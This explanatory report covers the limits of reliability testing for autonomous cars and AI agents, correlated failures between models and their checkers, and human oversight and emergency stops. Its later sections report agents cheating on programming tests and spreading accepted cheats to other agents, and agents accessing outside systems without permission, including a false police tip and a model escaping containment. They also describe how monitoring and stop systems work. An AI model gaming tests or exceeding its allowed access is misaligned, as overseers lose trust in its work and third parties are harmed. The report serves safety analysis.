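Clean trials improve the prediction further, because they make a badly faulty system less likely. The difficulty is that nobody knows q. The method is "conservative" because it uses whichever value gives the most pessimistic prediction. Working this out for a few cases gives:

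| Belief before testing that there are no faults | Chance of another clean run of the same length | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | At least 97.4% | At least 92.7% | At least 90.5% |
| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% | At least 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that after n hours without failure, engineers with strong prior confidence in a system can expect roughly another 10n. This is a large gain, but aviation needs far more. Rushby puts feasible testing at about 100,000 hours and the operating life of an aircraft type at about a billion. Ten times the feasible testing is about a million hours, a thousandth of that operating life.

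Manufacturers can close the rest of the gap in stages. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the manufacturer might need confidence for only 100,000 hours of flight, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. If the first year goes well, its record supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. They report that the safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects the method when it rests on testing and experience alone, but accepts it when there was justified confidence at the start. Early passengers also face a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage.

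The table also shows that little of the confidence comes from the tests. With a prior belief of 90 percent, the prediction for a run a hundred times as long is only 90.5 percent. Anyone who is overconfident before the tests will still be overconfident afterward, and a long record without failures will hide the mistake. The prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, and a good record on similar projects provides less than one might expect. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method that has succeeded on all of its first ten projects has only an 11/12, or 92 percent, chance of succeeding on the next.

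The problem is worse for trained AI models because, as Rushby points out, the only grounds for such a belief about a learned system are its training data. If developers already know that a model makes occasional mistakes, P is zero, and only the formula's second term remains, which shrinks with every trial. The method could still be useful for a guard simple enough that engineers have good reason to think it has no faults.

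### What Waymo's miles support

Driverless cars are the best test of these ideas, because they have now driven a distance that once seemed unattainable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

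That figure assumes a perfect record. Even very safe cars will eventually be involved in a death, and from then on the researchers need enough deaths to estimate a rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so they take far fewer miles:

| What the driving has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
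| The cars' own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That distance exceeds every injury figure in the table and is just short of the smallest figure for deaths.

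By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. The human figure leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises it to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The 82 percent already accounts for unreported crashes, although Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) suggests that they make the cars even safer than the figures imply. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

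An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar overall result. It covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the opposite pattern, with San Francisco having the largest reduction of the three cities, at 90 percent. The two studies cover different amounts of driving and may not count the same crashes, but a gap this wide makes the size of the benefit in any one city uncertain, though the existence of a benefit is much less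 in doubt.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. If they had been involved in one, the limit would be 1.7, so the cars could be much safer than people or somewhat more dangerous. Showing that they are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

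Serious crashes give indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together and reports 95 percent fewer of them than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper limit consistent with it is about 87 percent below the human figure. If a serious Waymo crash is about as likely to kill as a serious crash between human drivers, Waymo's cars almost certainly cause fewer deaths too. This inference is reasonable, but the death count can't yet confirm it.

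Waymo also changed its software during the period in which these miles were driven. An analysis of past crashes can average over the different versions, but a prediction has to assume that the current version is at least as safe as the earlier ones. Researchers have reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include prior confidence and, later, changes to the car or its use. One of these researchers, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reports that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

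### The faults that the miles did not rule out

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year.

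California's restriction followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 Waymo vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). A recall means a maker has found a safety defect in vehicles already in use, so the miles driven before the recall had not ruled out that defect.

This is consistent with the injury figures, because the comparison with human drivers covers ordinary streets, and a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injuries. But total mileage doesn't show how often the cars have met a particular situation. For a fault in handling closed freeway lanes, the n in the 3/n rule is the number of closed lanes the cars have met, which could be a few hundred in a record of 271 million miles. After 300 encounters without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 100.

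Finding faults in service is still very useful. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can't establish a low enough failure rate for critical systems such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby describe his statistical model, in which operators keep using a fleet and repair each fault after it appears. Under plausible assumptions, long-run safety improves significantly, even if some repairs are imperfect. If a system has 20 dangerous faults and engineers permanently remove each one after its first accident, there can be no more than 20 accidents, however long people use it. The argument is strongest when one failure does limited harm and engineers can tell what caused it. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones suggests that repairing a fault can be harder than finding it.

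### Testing agents

Software agents have a large advantage over cars and aircraft, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Suppose a run takes one minute and costs 10 cents, and the company can keep 1,000 copies running:

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 minutes | $3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 hours | $300,000 |
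| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5.7 years | $300 million |

The second row would have been unthinkable for most physical machines. A large company could afford it for every new version of an agent.

Somebody still has to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes longer than producing it. If a person spent five minutes checking each of three million runs, it would take 250,000 hours, or well over a century of full-time work. Large tests are therefore practical mainly where another program can check the answers.

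The runs must also be different enough to count separately. If a company runs each of 3,000 tasks ten times, it has 30,000 results but only 3,000 independent chances to find a task the agent can't do. The limit for a fault that depends on the task is therefore one in 1,000.

A more serious difficulty is that the tests may not resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that statistical tests must be a random sample of the situations that the system will actually meet, and that this is demanding even when the target is only one failure in 1,000. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of a kind that never appears in the tests, such as messages that mix two languages. The tests say nothing about them, and the agent might get every one wrong. After 30,000 clean runs, the highest failure rate in real use is then:

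0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1 in 100

Three million clean runs would barely change that. To support a limit of one in a million this way, the company would have to know that fewer than one request in a million falls outside the kinds it tested. It could get closer by drawing its tests at random from real customer requests, but customers may ask for different things next year.

Engineers can get around this problem for bridges and engine parts by testing them under heavier loads than they would bear in normal use. If a part survives, they have good reason to trust it under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. An agent that handles a 500-page contract correctly may still misread a short one.

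Extra tests also don't help if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Evidence from real work, such as the share of an agent's drafts that staff have to correct, avoids that problem, though the agent might act differently once nobody is checking its work.

Each update also needs fresh evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad repair could make a system. An agent's owner can repeat the tests overnight, but an aircraft maker can't repeat a million flight hours that quickly. If developers used the old tests to decide what to repair, though, passing them again is weak evidence, and the owner needs new tests.

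The 3/n rule applies only when inputs arrive at random, so it doesn't cover attackers, who look for inputs that cause failures. Suppose one message in ten million makes a payment agent send money to a stranger. Three million random tests would probably miss it. An attacker who could try a million messages a day would need about ten days to find it, and could then send it to every company that uses the agent, so the original failure rate would no longer predict how often the agent fails. For an agent that reads email from the public, a test record can show how often it fails on ordinary messages, but not how often someone will be able to trick it.

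### Uses within reach

Testing can give good support for failure-rate limits between one in 1,000 and one in a million if the agent has a narrow task, a program can check its answers, the tests come from real requests, and outsiders have little opportunity or reason to attack it. An agent that copies readings from a company's own meters into its accounts could qualify, as could one that sorts scanned forms by department. A general assistant with web access does not meet most of these conditions, so even a million test runs without a failure would be weak evidence about its next million tasks.

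How often the agent acts matters just as much. Butler and Finelli generally doubted that testing could show a low enough failure rate, but they made an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested very quickly. If a system acted once a day and each action took a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it met a failure-rate target that would take more than a million years to show for a system that acted ten times a second.

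Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to decide each morning how much to draw from each reservoir, and wants no more than one bad decision in 100 years. That is one in 36,500 decisions, so the agent would have to pass about 110,000 tests without a failure. At one minute per test, 100 copies of the agent could finish in under a day, but the company would still need realistic weather and demand for all 110,000 mornings. If an agent made a billion decisions a day, a limit of one bad decision a year would require more than a trillion tests without a failure.

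## Whether copies of a model and its checkers fail together

No company can run a trillion tests, but a company might hope to avoid them by combining two systems it can test. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one decision in 1,000, and a separate checker misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes, only one decision in a million should go wrong. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support each rate, compared with three million to support a rate of one in a million directly.

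Multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its checker is valid only if the two fail independently. If the checker tends to miss exactly the mistakes the agent tends to make, the pair may be hardly better than the agent alone, even though each did well in its own tests. The same is true of a backup system or a second opinion from another model.

### Why separate work still produces shared failures

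Programmers who never speak to each other can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this observation into a formula. They imagined a large population of programs written for the same job and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

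chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average difficulty is the failure rate of a typical program, so engineers who multiply two failure rates get only the first term. The variance they leave out is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Multiplying therefore almost always underestimates the chance that both programs in such a pair fail together.

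Suppose all failures fall on a difficult 1 percent of inputs, and each component fails on one in ten of those. Each then fails on one in 1,000 inputs overall. If the failures were independent, multiplying these rates would give a joint failure on one input in a million. But both components fail on one in 100 of the difficult inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times the independent rate. Once one component has failed, the input must be a difficult one, so the other has a 10 percent chance of failing on it instead of 0.1 percent.

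Voting has a similar weakness. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs will fail on it 64.8 percent of the time, which is worse than using one randomly chosen program. Voting helps only on inputs that most programs handle correctly.

Identical copies are the most likely to fail together, because they share every design fault, but small differences in timing or input can still keep them from failing at once. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers in which two copies of the same software ran slightly out of step and survived 82 percent of software failures, because many faults appeared only when the machine was in a particular state. In another experiment, a program that had failed ran again with slightly altered input, and its chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99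 percent, depending on the fault. A language model's output often varies from run to run, so a second run may correct a chance error, but not a misunderstanding that the model has every time.

Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to components built by different methods, which may have trouble with different inputs. A covariance replaces the variance and measures whether inputs that are hard for one component are also hard for the other. It can be negative, as when an agent fails only on handwritten invoices and its checker fails only on typed ones, so the two never fail together.

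### An experiment with 27 programs

By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and if they disagreed, the system disconnected and the aircraft flew on with backup procedures. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently.

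Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and checked its results against a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed at once.

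Multiplying two programs' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In a million tests, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times, including on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. Someone who assumed the failures were independent would expect less than one joint failure.

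About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which holds in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

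Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had themselves warned that it covered one small application and might not generalise. It showed that keeping programmers apart doesn't guarantee that their programs will fail independently, but it couldn't show how often failures would coincide in other applications.

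### Many organisations, one model

The same problem can affect organisations that have no connection except their supplier. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers using the same algorithm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can be worse off when they all screen applicants with one algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues studied how shared components could make models' outputs more alike, and how often every employer rejects the same person.

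Kim and colleagues simulated such a job market with real CVs, in which each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model and the same job description, 75 percent would get none. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20 percent still got no interview, so using a variety of models solved only part of the problem.

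An employer could defend some of those rejections, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. Monoculture may also help applicants on average. Peng and Garg argue that about the same number of people find jobs, while those with offers have more employers to choose from. Neither argument applies to someone whom every employer rejects because of the same mistake. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) raises a similar concern about trading systems that share data and designs.

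### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined two large sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Models | Questions | Agreement expected from guessing | Actual agreement |
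|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. A buyer who pairs the two best models available may therefore get less independence than they would expect from using different companies.

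These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A user who sees two different wrong answers can tell that something is wrong, whereas two identical ones look like confirmation. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both chose the right answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one.

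The shared mistakes also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, with its answers in place of the answer key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or model family, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a judge that grades by comparing the model's answers with its own gets 80 right. Both are wrong on 15, and on nine of those they choose the same wrong answer. The judge marks those nine correct but marks the model wrong on the five questions that only the judge got wrong, so the model scores 74 instead of 70. A judge that inspected the model's working might do better, but one that only compares answers can't detect a mistake that it would make itself.

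### Agents that use the same model

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from the work of agents. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured joint failures on tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. A conventional program scored both agents, so a shared error by an AI judge couldn't affect the results. The first agent always used a small model from the French company Mistral. The researchers changed the second agent's model and ran 6,000 tasks with each combination:

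| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Another model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| A model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When the first agent failed, a second agent using the same model succeeded only 8 percent of the time, compared with the 63 percent expected if their failures were independent. A second agent using another company's model succeeded only 13 percent of the time.

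A bad handover makes the next agent's job harder, which explains some of the overlap. But the same pattern appeared when agents worked on a task without seeing each other's output. In all three arrangements, switching to a different model significantly weakened the link between failures. Using a model from a different company brought no consistent further improvement. The middle row of the table has the most joint failures partly because the replacement model was weaker and failed half its tasks.

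These were small models that failed more than a third of the time. We can't apply the numbers to a frontier model that fails once in 10,000 tasks, because its few failures might overlap more or less than these did.

When a job needs every agent in a chain to succeed, it is better for their failures to fall on the same tasks. The two agents with the same model both succeeded on 59.7 percent of tasks, compared with the 38.1 percent expected if their failures were independent. But shared failures are much worse than independent ones when one agent is there to catch another's mistakes.

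Pan and colleagues cite this study when they warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that in some hierarchies agents exceeded their authority more often as a task passed through more levels, even when they completed more of the work. Pan and colleagues think an extra agent adds little if it only reprocesses what earlier agents passed on.

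### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike Eckhardt and Lee's programs, AI agents often see each other's work, so one agent's failure can cause another's, as in Vaid's 17 experiments on cheating. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the rules, agents could not use special tricks to pass the test and had to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

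Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 4 percent cheated if the record held only honest work, but 94 percent cheated after seeing a cheat that the automatic check had accepted. If five agents each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, all five would cheat on about one task in 600,000. At 94 percent, all five would cheat on nearly three-quarters of tasks.

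Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied cheats that had no approval. Even one sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

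Vaid then had another copy of the same model review the work. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. With a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, and 82 percent copied one labeled as accepted by the system.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Over three rounds, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent. When honest agents posted warnings, it grew to only 12 percent. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. But in a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat get accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared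 with 32 percent of those that had not.

The effect also varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer shouldn't assume that one company's models are immune.

Every task was a programming problem that was impossible to pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* offers some evidence from outside the laboratory, describing OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation says it isn't yet clear how strongly the suggestions influenced the agents, because agents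 probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The value of imperfect checks

A second component can be valuable even when it isn't independent. In the example with difficult inputs, it cut failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, which is a large improvement, though far short of the one in a million that independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues report a similar gain for Knight and Leveson's programs. Groups of three, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

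Cost used to limit N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. But if one model writes them all, the same mistakes could appear in every version.

Keeping developers apart can also do harm. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written versions of the 777's software because the separation would have restricted the discussions between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

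Checking can also be much easier than doing the work. In Vaid's experiments, the model that readily cheated as a programmer rejected nearly every cheat as a reviewer. Reviewing only required comparing the code with the rule, without having to choose between breaking the rule and failing a test. So two copies of a model needn't fail together if they do different jobs. The advantage is smaller when checking requires the same knowledge as the work, as with legal advice. A reviewer that misunderstands the law in the same way as the adviser will approve the mistake.

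A simple conventional check, such as comparing account numbers with a supplier register, shares even fewer faults with a model, because unusual wording or a persuasive email doesn't affect its result. Aircraft designers similarly measure speed with instruments based on different physical principles.

### Measuring how much credit a checker deserves

A checker's overall accuracy doesn't determine its value, because most of what it sees may be easy. What matters is how many of this particular agent's dangerous mistakes it misses:

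rate of uncaught mistakes = agent's mistake rate × share of those mistakes that the checker misses

The rate of uncaught mistakes is an agent's mistake rate multiplied by the share of those mistakes that its checker misses, whether or not the two fail independently. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 decisions, and its checker misses 1 percent of the mistakes in a standard test but 30 percent of the agent's own. A company that relied on the standard test might expect one uncaught mistake in 100,000 decisions, but it would get 30, because the checker reduces dangerous mistakes only by a factor of about three.

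To measure the second term, the company needs a set of the agent's real mistakes. It can't use the checker to find them, because the mistakes that matter are those the checker misses. It has to examine a random sample of the agent's work, including work the checker approved, using people or a reliable test with known answers. The company then counts how many of the mistakes the checker catches. By the 3/n rule, 300 mistakes with none missed would support a miss rate of at most one in 100. An agent that errs once in 1,000 decisions would take about 300,000 decisions to make that many mistakes, and mistakes with the same cause shouldn't count separately.

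Planting mistakes takes less work than collecting the agent's own, but planted mistakes may not resemble real ones. Vaid found that agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. A checker might also respond differently to the two kinds. Kim and colleagues advise testing each combination of model and judge against known answers.

For systems with several agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose recording which agents succeed together and calculating the worst result consistent with those records. In one test, all four agents succeeded on 53 percent of 717 tasks. Records of how each agent and each pair performed were enough to guarantee a rate of only 25 percent. Adding records for every group of three raised the guaranteed rate to 41 percent without any new tasks.

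None of this makes it easier to show that a failure rate is extremely low. To show that an agent with one mistake in 1,000 decisions and its checker together fail only once in a billion, the company would have to show that the checker misses at most one in a million of the agent's mistakes. That takes three million mistakes, and the agent would need three billion decisions to make them, the same number needed to test the pair directly. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. They also thought the informal arguments for independence were too weak to replace experimental evidence.

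If nobody has tested an AI checker on the agent's own mistakes, the cautious assumption is that it misses all of them. An agent that makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 decisions would then be assumed to have the same error rate with the checker in place, however accurate the checker is in other tests. A check simple enough to analyse can be counted as reducing that rate without such testing, if engineers can show which mistakes it will always catch.

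## Whether a person or an emergency stop can act in time

When an agent makes a dangerous mistake and its checker misses it, the remaining defence is a person who notices the harm and stops the system. Several recent proposals add an emergency stop, which bills and news reports call a kill switch. Either helps only if it acts before the system has done most of its damage.

### The case for human control

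One reason supporters give for human control is accountability, which doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes than machines. If an official approves an AI's decision to refuse a benefit, the applicant can demand an explanation from the official, appeal, and perhaps sue. Nobody can discipline a model, and a company can blame its faults on software that no employee wrote.

People can also use knowledge that a machine's designers never thought to include. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

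Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, says in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that he wants AI to advance, but that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

The European Union has turned this view into a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. The original law applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article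 14 sets no limit on how long a stop may take, so makers have to work out what is fast enough.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, applies the same principle to the model. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept a shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A model that followed it would be easier to halt, but someone would still have to notice the problem and decide to halt it.

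### Detecting

Knight Capital's staff received warning emails before the market opened but didn't read them. AI companies have had a similar problem with their own records, which can hold evidence of a failure for months before anyone finds it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic found that the effects were minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in one case on 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

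An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old records because of a different incident, and emailed the government on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Australia's prime minister said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show officials in Canberra also caused delays.

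Even a deliberate search can miss a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't discover the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

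These delays indicate how long a continuing fault might have run unnoticed. An agent that sent one false tip a minute for 81 days would send more than 116,000. The delays don't measure how much time anyone had to stop a single action. A false tip takes a moment to send, and the police would have received it even if Anthropic had noticed it a minute later. The true delays may be longer, because the list can't include incidents that nobody has found.

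Companies can detect problems much faster if they monitor agents while the agents work. In August OpenAI described such a system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern, but this target doesn't limit the delay for behaviour that the system misses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

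### Deciding

Once an alarm sounds, someone has to judge whether it is real. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions this bias by name.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to mention an event that the instruments showed, the volunteers who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Volunteers with the aid also followed some of its wrong advice, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

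The same weakness can kill people when there is little time to think. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

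The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at its own side nearly a third of the time. In a minute, a person can press a button but can rarely discover why the software is wrong. Petrov had a reason to doubt his alarm that didn't come from the alarm system, while the Patriot crews had much less information to judge by.

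Users of AI agents face less danger but many more decisions. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users approve without thinking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and its user refuses 70. A user who recognises danger will refuse all ten, while one who refuses at random will approve about nine of them. To tell these users apart, a company would have to find out whether they approved the dangerous requests.

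Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising the work as a whole, which may be a sensible use of their attention. This approach works only if the agent is slow enough to watch and its mistakes are visible.

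An organisation can make hesitation less dangerous by making a pause the default when nobody is sure. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With Robodebt, by contrast, indecision led to more debt notices.

### Halting

By November OpenAI had also described a way to carry out the decision quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* is a central system that tracks the jobs its models are doing for research and can stop any of them. A model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At 1,000 actions a second, that still allows 35,000 actions, but it is a small part of the total. The table combines the 35 seconds with OpenAI's August targets and compares them with a real incident on 20 September, for which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses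 training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times:

| Stage | OpenAI's targets | Actions at 1,000 a second | 20 September incident | Actions at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 minutes | 1.8 million | 15 minutes | 900,000 |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 1.8 million | 3 minutes, to acknowledge the alert | 180,000 |
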